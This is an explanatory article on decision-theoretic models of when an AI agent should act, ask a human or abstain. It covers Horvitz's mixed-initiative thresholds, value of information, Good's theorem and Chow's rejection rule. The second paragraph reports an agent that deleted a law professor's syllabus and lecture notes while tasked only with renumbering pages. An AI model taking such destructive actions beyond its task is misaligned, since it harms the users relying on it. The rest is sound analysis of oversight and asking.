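# When an AI agent should ask a human and when it should act: decision-theoretic models

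## The choice between acting, asking and leaving things alone

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking flights, editing code or moving files. Instructions rarely settle every detail, so an agent is often unsure what the user wants. It can then act on its best guess, ask the user, or leave the matter alone. A wrong guess may destroy something, a question takes up the user's time, and an agent that leaves everything alone does no useful work. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, puts these drawbacks on one scale so that an agent or its designer can compare them.

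The choice between acting, asking and leaving things alone arises even in routine work. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, that an agent assigned to renumber pages had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. Answering a question before the deletion would have taken him a few seconds. But an agent asks only if it has some doubt, and decision theory starts by expressing that doubt as a number.

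### States, acts and expected loss

Acts are the things a decision-maker can do. States are the facts outside its control that affect how things turn out, and each pairing of an act with a state gives an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and scores the outcomes 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. These scores are utilities, and the expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

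If the same three outcomes are scored 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of preference is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The decision therefore depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, as well as on which is worse.

The probabilities usually represent degrees of belief, meaning how confident the decision-maker is in each state given the evidence so far. In the models of asking, an agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world or intentions of the user. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of a thousand possible problems, about a hundred of them turn out to be real.

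Counting losses is more natural than counting utilities when an agent might break things. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, so the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

### A folder on a shared drive

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear old folders from a shared drive, and the agent finds one that nobody has opened for a long time. The agent estimates that the probability that someone still needs the folder is q = 0.1. This q is the error probability, meaning the agent's probability that acting (here, deleting the folder) would be wrong.

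If the agent deletes a folder that someone needs, the loss is L = 100, called the stakes. If it leaves a disposable folder in place, the loss is F = 5, called the fallback cost, for the clutter and the unfinished job. Leaving the folder is a safe fallback because it avoids the severe loss and risks only a small one. Asking the folder's owner brings a loss of c = 2, which includes the owner's time, the interruption and the delay. Assume for now that the owner always answers correctly, so the agent then does the right thing and loses nothing further. The losses can be measured in minutes or dollars, as long as they all share the same unit.

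| Option | Nobody needs the folder (0.9) | Someone needs it (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Leave | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent should ask, even though it is 90% sure that deleting would do no harm.

The best choice depends on q. The expected loss is qL for deleting, (1 − q)F for leaving and c for asking. Deleting is better than asking when qL < c, or q < c/L = 0.02. Leaving is better than asking when (1 − q)F < c, or q > 1 − c/F = 0.6. The agent should ask when q is between 0.02 and 0.6.

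| q | Delete | Leave | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Delete |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1 | 2 | Leave |

Above the upper threshold, the agent leaves the folder alone without asking, even though the folder is more likely to matter, because only deleting it is dangerous. When someone probably needs the folder, keeping it does almost no harm, and the owner's reply would most likely confirm what the agent was already going to do.

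If the agent could not ask, it would have a single threshold, the value of q at which deleting and leaving have the same expected loss. Setting qL equal to (1 − q)F gives q = F/(L + F) = 5/105, or about 0.048. Both options then have an expected loss of about 4.76. This is also the maximum value of information in this example, meaning the most an answer can be worth before subtracting the loss from asking. The agent should therefore never ask if asking adds a loss of 5.

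The stakes L affect only the lower threshold, and the fallback cost F affects only the upper one. If L rises to 1,000, the agent may delete without asking only when q is below 0.002, but it still stops asking at 0.6. If the drive keeps backups, so that the loss from a wrong deletion is only 10, the lower threshold rises to 0.2. The agent with q = 0.1 should then delete without asking, at an expected loss of 1. Baude's Dropbox copies reduced the damage in much the same way.

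### Horvitz's thresholds and the LookOut system

For software agents, this three-way scheme goes back to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) addressed a dispute between designers who wanted programs to automate tasks and designers who wanted better tools for people to operate by hand. A mixed-initiative interface combines the two, so that either the user or the program can start an action. Three of the paper's twelve principles bear directly on asking. A program should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting under that uncertainty, and use dialog to resolve important doubts, while taking into account the risk of bothering the user needlessly.

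Horvitz writes G for the user having a certain goal, A for the program acting on it, and p(G|E) for the probability of the goal given the evidence E. The four outcomes combine G or ¬G with A or ¬A, where ¬ means "not", and each has a utility between 0 and 1. The folder example fits this form if G means that the user would want the folder gone, so that p(G|E) is 1 − q, and if each loss is divided by 100 and subtracted from 1 to give a utility.

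| Outcome | Horvitz's symbol | Folder example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, and the user has the goal | u(A,G) | 1 |
| Acts, and the user does not have it | u(A,¬G) | 0 |
| Does not act, and the user has the goal | u(¬A,G) | 0.95 |
| Does not act, and the user does not have it | u(¬A,¬G) | 1 |

The expected utility of acting is p(G|E) u(A,G) + [1 − p(G|E)] u(A,¬G), and the expected utility of not acting has the same form with ¬A in place of A. Plotted against the probability of the goal, each is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold p\*, above which the program should act. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives

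p\* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The first bracket is the harm of an unwanted action, and the last is the benefit of a wanted one. For the folder, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 0.952, so the agent should delete the folder only if it is more than 95.2% sure that nobody needs it. This is equivalent to the single threshold of q = 0.048, because 1 − 0.952 = 0.048.

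Horvitz then adds a third line for dialog, with utilities u(D,G) and u(D,¬G) for asking a user who does or does not have the goal. Asking is typically better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one without asking. When this holds, two thresholds replace p\*, one between inaction and dialog and one between dialog and action. If both dialog utilities are 0.98, the thresholds for the folder are 0.4 and 0.98, which correspond to q = 0.6 and q = 0.02.

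These numbers can change during the day. If a user is concentrating hard on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold for acting rises. A bigger screen lowers the threshold because an unneeded window covers less of the user's work. Haste also lowers it, because a rushed user loses more when the program fails to help.

Horvitz built the scheme into LookOut, an add-on for the Microsoft Outlook mail and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a support vector machine, a standard method for classifying text, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on that probability and the utilities, LookOut waited, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it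 could not work out a day and time, it showed a suitable week instead of making a poor guess.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds is easier, but they still imply utilities. A user who lets the folder agent delete when q is below 0.02 is implicitly treating a wrong deletion as fifty times as bad as a question. The paper gives little evidence that the scheme helps people. Horvitz reports studies of when users were ready for an offer of help, but does not compare users with and without the thresholds.

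A medical model had the same structure nearly two decades earlier. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. Ordering a test corresponds to asking a question. Because the test can be wrong or harm the patient, both thresholds depend on its reliability and risks.

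A recent version for robots supplies some of the measurement that LookOut lacked. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a check that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and a table gives the loss for each choice in each case. Executing an unsafe instruction loses 20, refusing a clear one loses 4 and asking about a clear one loses 1. Asking about an unsafe one loses 2, because the robot may execute it if the person insists. If the only doubt is between clear and unsafe, the robot should execute when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5, and ask in between. If the only doubt is between clear and ambiguous, it should execute when that probability is above 5/6 and ask otherwise.

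Derner tested the check on the written decisions of three small language models. On household instructions, its mean loss was 0.28 per item, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the losses and an agent with no check. In two new robot settings, its loss was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher, and it executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. The check minimizes losses set by the same kind of table used in the scoring, and Derner presents the table's values as a preference, not an estimate of real damage. The results therefore support the method for an operator who accepts those values, but they cannot show that the values are right.

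### Asking, deferring and abstaining

Asking is only one way to involve a person, and the models differ in who makes the decision. When an agent asks, it uses the human's reply as evidence and then makes the choice itself. When it defers, it lets the human choose. When it abstains, it declines to decide the case and takes a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards.

Leaving a folder in place is not abstaining in this sense, because the loss depends on whether anyone needed the folder. The difference between asking and deferring matters less if the owner is always right, since the outcome for the folder is the same. It matters a good deal when people make mistakes, because only an agent that asks can weigh a doubtful reply against its other evidence. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Derner's check draws on theory in which the middle region is labelled "deferment",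 although the robot asks one question and then decides for itself.

### What a confidence threshold leaves out

A common, simpler rule is for the agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level and otherwise act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Value of Information* that designers have to tune that level by hand for every task and every burden of asking, because the rule ignores the consequences of a mistake and whether an answer is worth the user's effort. Their experiments include a guessing game in which naming the right animal earns 1 point and a medical version in which the right diagnosis earns 10. An agent that is 85% sure in both has a much stronger reason to ask one more question in the medical version.

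The folder example shows the same thing with the agent's confidence held at 90%. The agent should delete the folder if backups reduce L to 10, ask if L = 100 and c = 2, and leave the folder alone if L = 100 and c = 5. No fixed confidence threshold gives all three answers. A threshold calculated from L and c, such as 0.98 for the original folder, works for that case but can give the wrong answer when L or c changes.

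An agent can also be confident about the wrong thing. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers an assistant that takes spoken commands. It may be 95% sure of the words it heard, but it also needs to know who spoke and whether they were addressing it. At 95% for each, the probability that it is right about all three is only about 0.86. In the paper's example, where a correct action gains 1 and a clarifying question subtracts 0.3, this justifies acting without asking only if a wrong action loses no more than about 1.1. As the loss from a wrong action grows, the confidence needed to act without asking approaches certainty.

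Even a good estimate of the risk of failure may not tell an agent when to seek help. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two agents partway through a task can face the same risk of failure, even though a quick question would rescue one and come too late for the other. Intervening whenever the risk passes a threshold is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening always rises with the risk. The folder example fails that condition even though it involves only one decision. As q rises from zero, the net saving from asking grows to a peak of 2.76 at about q = 0.048, then shrinks. At q = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain, asking saves only 0.5, and by q = 0.6 it saves nothing.

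## What an answer is worth

An answer benefits an agent only if it can lead the agent to a better choice. The value of information is the expected value of the agent's best choice after the answer, averaged over the answers it might get, minus the expected value of its best choice now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Dong and colleagues use it for language-model agents.

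Write θ for the state (here, what the user wants), b(θ) for the agent's belief and U(θ, a) for the utility of option a in that state. The best the agent can do now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If the agent asks question Q and hears answer y, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief, b_y. The rule multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of hearing y in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The best choice is now worth V(b_y). Since the agent does not know the answer in advance, it weights each possible answer by its probability p(y):

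VoI(Q) = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

VoI(Q), the value of information from query Q, is a gross value. The net value is VoI(Q) − c, where c is the query cost, and the agent should ask only if the net value is positive.

In the folder example, the best choice without asking is to leave the folder, at an expected loss of 4.5. A correct answer reduces that loss to zero, so the answer is worth 4.5, and the net gain from asking is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. A sensible agent would not delete the folder on its present evidence, so comparing asking with deletion, which has an expected loss of 10, would overstate the net gain as 8.

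### Perfect and imperfect information

An answer that removes all doubt is perfect information. Most evidence leaves some doubt, and so do people's answers, because people make mistakes. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three quantities. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning every uncertain quantity exactly, and no evidence can be worth more. The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning one of those quantities exactly. The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular study whose results leave some doubt.

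Suppose the folder agent can search the company's current documents for links to the folder. Such links exist for 80% of the folders that someone needs and 10% of the folders that nobody needs. The table splits each option's expected loss by whether the search finds a link.

| Result of the search | Probability | Loss from deleting | Loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link found | 0.17 | 8 | 0.45 |
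| No link found | 0.83 | 2 | 4.05 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 4.5 |

The agent should leave the folder if it finds a link and delete it if it finds none, which gives an expected loss of 0.45 + 2 = 2.45. The search is worth 4.5 − 2.45 = 2.05, less than half the value of perfect information. If searching added as much loss as asking the owner, the net gain would be only 0.05.

A weaker search can be worth nothing because no result would change what the agent does. If only 50% of needed folders have a link, finding no link lowers the probability that someone needs the folder from 0.1 to about 0.058. Deleting the folder is better than leaving it only when that probability is below 0.048, so the agent leaves the folder whatever the search finds.

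### Value as expected regret

Regret is the difference between the best result possible in the true state and the result of the agent's choice. An agent that leaves the folder has a regret of 5 if nobody needed it and 0 if someone did. Its expected regret is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which equals the value of perfect information.

The two are always equal. If a\* is the best option on present evidence, the value of perfect information is

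E[maxₐ U(θ, a)] − E[U(θ, a\*)] = E[maxₐ U(θ, a) − U(θ, a\*)]

and the right-hand side is the expected regret of a\*. An agent can therefore find the most an answer could be worth by asking itself how often its current plan would turn out wrong, and by how much.

In an example about traffic pollution, Jackson and colleagues estimate that halving transport emissions would avert 375 strokes a year, with a 95% interval from 120 to 800. A government that considers the policy worthwhile only above 500 should reject it for now. If the true figure is 300, rejecting the policy was right and the regret is zero, but if it is 700, the regret is 700 − 500 = 200 strokes. Averaging the regret over many simulated values gives the value of perfect information, and simulations that would not change the decision add nothing to it.

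### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and can ignore what it learns. Frank Ramsey had already written an unpublished version in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson. L. J. Savage published a proof in 1954.

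The proof takes a few lines. For each option a and answer y, let

g(a, y) = Σ_θ p(θ, y) U(θ, a)

The term g(a, y) is the part of option a's expected utility that comes from cases in which the answer would be y. An agent that does not ask has to choose one option for every possible answer, so it gets maxₐ Σ_y g(a, y). An agent that asks can choose after hearing the answer, so it gets Σ_y maxₐ g(a, y). The option that is best without asking is still available after every answer, so each term of the second sum is at least as large as that option's term, and the second total is at least as large as the first. The totals are equal only if a single option is best, or tied for best, after every possible answer.

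The link search table shows the same thing with losses. Without the search, the agent must accept one of the column totals, 10 or 4.5, whereas with it the agent takes the smaller loss in each row.

The theorem is about expected value, so information can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. There is a 2% chance that someone needs the folder but the search finds no link. The agent then deletes a folder it would otherwise have kept, and loses 100.

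### Assumptions that can fail

The theorem applies only to information that is free of every kind of cost, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, list money, time and lost opportunities as costs. It therefore gives an agent no reason to ask a question when the burden of interrupting the human outweighs the value of the answer.

Asking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film comedy in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader would enjoy the novel more, but not after learning who the villain is. Similarly, the owner of a forgotten folder on the shared drive may start using it again because the agent asked about it.

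The agent must respond to the answer rationally, and must expect to do so. Skyrms points out that someone who knows he will conclude the opposite of what the evidence supports has good reason to avoid evidence. A more ordinary failure is counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI system's advice as independent of their own information when the two partly overlap. In some cases, informative advice then makes the person's decisions worse. An agent could make the same error if it asked two colleagues who had consulted the same outdated list and treated their replies as separate confirmation.

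A less obvious assumption is that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and 60 possible positions for its single hand. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. If the hand points to 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so the evidence favours "even". If it points to an even number, the evidence favours "odd". Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays $1 if correct. A person would decline both bets before looking, but after looking would always buy the losing one. The example depends on the person not knowing which three positions the glance left open, since that knowledge would reveal the middle one. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this.

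The proof also relies on a standard form of expected utility theory. Skyrms shows that the proof fails in evidential decision theory, where a person's own choice counts as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the person to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Under evidential decision theory, the person should take the closed box alone. But anyone who looked inside first would then take both, whatever the box held, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left it empty. A follower of the theory should therefore refuse a free look.

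### Value and uncertainty reduction

Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, Σ p log₂(1/p) over the possible states, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits. A question's information gain is the expected fall in entropy after it is answered. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that drafts several clarifying questions and simulates the user's replies. After each reply, a set of language models answers the original request again, and the system keeps the question that most reduces the spread of their answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also measures a question's usefulness by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal.

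An agent that chooses questions by information gain can choose the wrong one. Suppose one of eight teams, all equally likely, made the folder. The probability that someone needs it is 0.06 for four of the teams and 0.14 for the other four, so the average is still 0.1. The agent can ask either which team made the folder or whether anyone needs it, and the answer will be correct.

| Question | Entropy removed | Best action afterwards | Value |
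|---|---|---|---|
| Which team made it? | 3 bits | Leave, whichever team it was | 0 |
| Does anyone need it? | 0.47 bits | Delete or leave, depending on the answer | 4.5 |

An answer that names the team removes most of the 3.46 bits of uncertainty about the folder. It also changes the probability that someone needs the folder, but that probability never falls below 0.048, so the agent leaves the folder in place whichever team is named.

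Information gain works in this example if the agent counts only uncertainty about whether anyone needs the folder. It is still an unreliable measure of an answer's value, because entropy depends only on probabilities, and that value also depends on losses. If backups cut the loss from a wrong deletion to 10, the owner's answer still removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but its value falls from 4.5 to 1. Entropy peaks at 1 bit when q = 0.5, but with the original losses an answer is worth most when q is about 0.048, where entropy is only 0.28 bits.

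The two measures sometimes agree. As Amin and colleagues note, the value of a signal equals its information gain if the decision is what probability to report and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. That suits a forecaster better than an agent that has to decide whether to delete a folder. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also recovers information gain as a special case, under conditions that include zero costs and actions that reveal nothing. Information gain remains useful when nobody has specified a decision, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that some information may be worth pursuing without one.

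*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others sound just as important but do not. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so learning it beforehand would not have saved any money. The true price of maltose is worth asking about because it changes the best blend.

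Four leading language models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes that did not, so they were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones. Tang and colleagues measure a fact's importance by minimax regret, the smallest worst-case loss that a plan made without the fact can guarantee. For the folder, minimax regret would be 5 whatever the value of q, because leaving the folder never loses more than 5. Their figures therefore show which facts can matter, but not how much each is worth on average.

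### When one question is not enough

An agent that values each question separately can miss a pair of questions worth asking together. Suppose it should merge two teams' folders if the teams use the same file-naming scheme, and keep them separate otherwise. Each team independently uses scheme A or scheme B with equal probability. The agent loses 10 points for a wrong choice and 1 point for each question it asks.

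| Plan | Query cost | Expected loss from error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose now | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask one team, then choose | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Ask both teams, then choose | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Learning that one team uses scheme A leaves the chance of a match at one half, so either answer alone is worth nothing. An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore chooses without asking and expects to lose 5. Asking both teams would bring the total down to 2.

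Decision analysts call the short-sighted calculation myopic. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain that practitioners rely on it because an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable. Dong and colleagues also look ahead only one question. Their agent stops when no single question has a positive net value, so it would not ask either team.

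Switching to information gain does not reliably solve the problem. An agent that measured its uncertainty about the two naming schemes would ask both teams, since each answer removes one of the two bits. But an agent that measured its uncertainty about whether the schemes match would expect no gain from the first answer. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the same structure to show that two observations that are uninformative separately can settle a question together.

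This also happens in less artificial problems. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride causes zero regret if the agent has only its original records, but a regret of 0.141 once it knows the other missing facts. The opposite happens with one vehicle's early return time, where the regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007 once the agent knows the rest.

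The weaker link search, which finds a link for only half of the needed folders, is another example. One such search was worth nothing. Suppose the agent can run two, on separate sets of documents, with results that are independent given whether anyone needs the folder. If neither finds a link, the probability that someone needs the folder falls to about 0.033, low enough for the agent to delete it. The pair is worth about 1.15. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, describe this as needing several observations before the evidence is strong enough to change the action. Picking the best observation at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible total value if each new observation adds no more than it would have added earlier. The value of information does not always meet that condition, so the guarantee does not apply.

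Sometimes a better question avoids the difficulty. If one person knows both teams' naming schemes, the agent can ask that person whether the schemes match. The answer is worth 5 and the penalty for asking is 1, so even an agent that looks only one question ahead will ask.

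## Abstaining when an error costs more than a referral

Calculating the value of an answer requires a list of possible replies and a probability for each. An older rule needs neither because it assigns a fixed penalty to not deciding. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published it in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject them. In a 1970 paper written at IBM, Chow worked out how many errors each extra rejection prevents. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

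Chow's machine is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of several classes. It abstains when it rejects a character. The 1970 paper mentions a second scan or manual inspection as possible next steps after a rejection.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier gives its likeliest class a probability of p. If it decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L, where L is the loss from an error. If it abstains, it loses c. Abstaining is better when

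c < (1 − p)L, or p < 1 − c/L

If abstaining has a loss of c = 2 and an error has a loss of L = 100, the classifier should decide only when its probability of being correct is at least 98%. At 97%, deciding has an expected loss of 3, which is more than the loss of 2 from abstaining.

Chow also allowed for correct decisions that cost something. If Wc, We and Wr are the losses from a correct decision, an error and a rejection, the classifier abstains when p is below 1 − t, where

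t = (Wr − Wc)/(We − Wc)

This t, the rejection threshold, equals c/L when correct decisions cost nothing. The most likely of n classes always has a probability of at least 1/n, so abstaining cannot help once t reaches 1 − 1/n. With two classes, a referral therefore cannot help if it costs at least half as much as an error.

### Errors and referrals with different costs

Chow's first paper gave each kind of error its own weight, since registering a four as an asterisk might be less serious than registering it as a nine. Suppose the first mistake has a loss of 10, the second a loss of 100 and a rejection a loss of 2. If a mark is 95% likely to be a nine and 5% likely to be a four, reading it as a nine has an expected loss of 5, so the machine should reject it. If a mark is 95% likely to be an asterisk and 5% likely to be a four, reading it as an asterisk has an expected loss of only 0.5, so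 the machine should accept it, even though its confidence is the same in both cases. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss of the prediction is at least c, the loss from abstaining.

For the folder on the shared drive, the two labels are "disposable" and "needed". Under the rule, the agent should refer the folder when q is between 0.02 and 0.6, the same range as for asking an owner who is always right. If each mistake lost 100, the upper limit would be 0.98, and the agent would refer many folders it could safely leave in place.

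The cost of a referral can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) replaces c with c(x), the cost of referring case x. A folder's owner might be at their desk (c = 2) or on leave (c = 10). If the owner is on leave, the agent needs to be only 90% sure to delete the folder without a referral.

Cheng and colleagues extend the rule to numerical estimates, such as how many hours a job will take. If the loss is the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. The program should abstain when the variance exceeds the referral cost, c(x). If the standard deviation is 3 hours, the variance is 9, so the program should abstain when c(x) is less than 9.

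### How many errors a rejection prevents

A stricter threshold reduces errors but sends more cases to people. Chow's 1970 paper illustrates the trade-off with two equally likely classes whose measurements follow bell curves. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart.

| Rejection threshold t | Confidence needed to decide | Share of cases rejected | Share of cases decided wrongly |
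|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 33.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 52.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 82.6% | 0.16% |

Rejecting the first third of cases prevents more than two-thirds of the errors. Raising the rejection rate from 52% to 83% lowers the error rate by only 1.6 percentage points, because the most doubtful cases have already been rejected. A case at the threshold has a probability t of being wrong, so the slope of the curve of errors against rejections is −t. At t = 0.02, fifty more rejections prevent one error and give up 49 correct decisions.

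If L = 100 and c = 2, this classifier has an expected loss of about 1.81 per case, of which 1.65 comes from referrals. Referring every case to a person would give a loss of 2 per case, so using the classifier is only slightly better. Saving much work at these stakes would require better evidence.

Chow also showed how to find the error rate without identifying any errors. Cases that a classifier accepts at one threshold but would reject at a slightly stricter one are wrong with a probability close to that threshold. Adding up these slices gives

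E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

where E is the error rate and R(s) is the share of cases rejected at threshold s. An operator can therefore estimate errors by counting rejections, which avoids the expense of having people check the results. The method works only if the probabilities are correct. Chow suggested testing a model's assumptions by comparing the trade-off curve they predict with the one observed on checked cases.

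### Limits on rejection when costs are unknown

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that people often cannot say what a referral costs. A designer can instead set a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier decides, and have it decide as many as possible within that limit. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also describes the reverse, which is to set a minimum share of cases to decide and make those decisions as accurate as possible. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), a cap on rejections is suitable when the bottleneck is how fast people can process the rejected cases.

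In 1957, Chow had already found the best rule for a fixed rejection rate when all errors are equally serious. It uses the same kind of threshold on the highest probability, set at whatever level produces the required rate. Capping the rejection rate therefore implies a judgment about how bad an error is relative to a referral. In the bell-curve example, a cap of one-third gives t = 0.2, which means treating an error as five times as bad as a referral.

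According to *MOBA* (2019), an earlier method that caps the overall rejection rate still needs at least the ratio of the costs of the different errors. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, avoid needing this ratio by setting a separate cap for each class. In one test, they used records of abalone, a shellfish, with 335 cases in the rare class and 3,842 in the common one. With a single 30% cap and equal error costs, the earlier method rejected 73% of the rare class and 27% of the common class. With a 30% cap on each class, the new method rejected 28% of the rare class and 29% of the common class.

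Equal rejection rates are not always desirable, however. If the rare cases are the dangerous ones, an operator may want people to review most of them. Choosing the caps still requires judging which mistakes matter.

### Learning the threshold directly

Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an error loses 1 and a rejection loses 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Estimating the exact probability is harder than finding which side of the threshold it is on, and the estimates can be unreliable, especially from flexible models such as deep neural networks.

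Charoenphakdee and colleagues instead train classifiers with unequal penalties. Suppose any mistake about a folder loses 100 and a referral loses 2. One classifier is penalized 49 times as much for calling a needed folder disposable as for calling a disposable folder needed. It minimizes its expected penalty by picking out only folders that are more than 98% likely to be disposable, because the expected penalties for the two choices are equal at 98% (0.02 × 49 = 0.98 × 1). A second classifier, with the penalties swapped, picks out folders that are more than 98% likely to be needed. The agent refers any folder that neither classifier picks out. For more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class and abstains if none of them picks out the case.

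Cheng and colleagues apply a similar idea to numerical estimates. They train a second model, a rejector, to accept cases in which the squared error tends to be smaller than the penalty for a referral. This doesn't require estimating the variance. But if the estimates are poor everywhere, the rejector can minimize its loss by rejecting every case.

If the threshold is learned directly, the designer must retrain the classifiers whenever L or c changes, whereas a system with good probability estimates needs only a new threshold. A 98% threshold also requires enough training data to include the rare exceptions.

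*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested abstention on a public set of 47,837 IT support requests, each belonging in one of eight queues. It assigned a loss of 0 to a correct routing, 1 to a referral to a person and 5 to a wrong routing. With these losses, a classifier should route a request itself when it is at least 80% sure of the queue. For a simple statistical classifier trained on 33,486 requests, the best threshold in preliminary tests was a score of 60%, which suggests that its scores understated its accuracy. On new requests, abstaining reduced the classifier's average loss from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of requests routed wrongly from 15.3% to 3.5%.

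Gupta also tested four inexpensive language models, which were given only the names of the queues and at most 24 examples. The best was right 47.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, with examples in its prompt, gave a confidence of 100% on every request but was right on only 45.9%. Gupta used its results on a separate set of requests to correct the confidence to 48%. This was close to the model's accuracy, but it was the same for every request, so it could not help separate easy requests from hard ones. At the 80% threshold, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every request to a person, and the eighth routed only 19 of 1,000 itself.

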